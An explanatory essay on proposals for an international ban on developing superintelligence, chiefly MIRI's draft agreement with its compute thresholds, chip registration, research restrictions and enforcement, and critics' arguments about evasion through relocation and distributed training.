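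In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement was a few lines long and left open how to enforce the prohibition. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) had already gone further, with draft treaty language for a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development.

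The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, has worked out such a ban in more detail. It spent most of its history on technical safety research but turned towards policy in 2023, according to its report *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). It fears that companies will build systems whose goals are incompatible with human survival before anyone knows how to prevent this.

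*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by MIRI's governance team (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Its members would limit the scale of AI training and ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. People could keep using current AI systems that are safe.

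The draft forbids training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations and requires monitoring of those above 10<sup>22</sup>. Kimi K2.5 would have exceeded the limit almost sixfold. Covenant-72B used about half the limit, so it would have been allowed only with monitoring. The draft also requires any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s to be in a monitored facility. Eight B200s are equivalent to about 18 H100s, so a single participant in Covenant-72B would have needed to register.

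A limit on compute alone would weaken over time. Moonshot matched Grok 4's score with about one eighty-sixth of the compute, and better methods might eventually reduce the compute needed for a dangerous system to below the threshold. This is the main argument for restricting research as well as chips. The draft's list of restricted subjects includes distributed training because this method could let people avoid the monitored data centres.

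Restricting research means acting against people. An international agreement binds states, so each member would have to pass its own law and set its own penalties for researchers who broke it. Some measures would also affect people who had done nothing wrong. The checks suggested in the draft include interviewing researchers who used to work on restricted subjects and tracking where they work now. Like China's reported travel approvals, these checks would single people out for what they know.

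Supporters mainly argue that secret research would be hard to hide because of its size. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips from a handful of manufacturers, a lot of electricity and a large staff, any of whom could inform the authorities. MIRI's draft agreement would protect such informants. It would also keep advanced chips from countries outside the agreement, in case research moved abroad. As a last resort, it would allow members to disable facilities in a country that went ahead anyway.

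Critics expect more evasion. In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire* (2023), the AI researcher Nora Belrose considered a pause that some countries refused to join. She predicted that illegal laboratories would rent computers in those countries, and that the researchers least cautious about safety would move there to continue their work. She also warned that chips would keep improving during a pause, so AI could advance very suddenly when it ended.

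Her argument about relocation is weaker against an agreement that includes both the United States and China, because most of the people and chips are in those two countries, but it applies fully if either stays out. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not yet exist.

The evidence on distributed training mostly favours the supporters for now. A secret network of volunteers would have to do better than Covenant-72B while hiding its members and chips, and groups that hide usually work more slowly. But Epoch AI points out that many proposals for regulating AI depend on internet training staying far behind the frontier. An agreement of this kind would therefore need someone to measure that gap regularly and lower the limits if it closed.

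Secret work on better training methods would be harder to detect than a secret training run. A few researchers can test an idea on a small model with a modest number of chips, and inspectors could hardly distinguish this from permitted work. The researchers would still need a large run to turn the idea into a powerful system. The most dangerous evader would therefore be a government, which can supply a data centre and keep inspectors out. Governments were also the Khan network's main customers.

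A ban would also leave thousands of specialists looking for other work, and a country outside the agreement could try to hire them. Modest grants like those for former Soviet weapons scientists would not be enough to prevent this. Leading AI researchers earn so much that a similar scheme would be very expensive, unless most of them were content to build the kinds of AI that remained legal.
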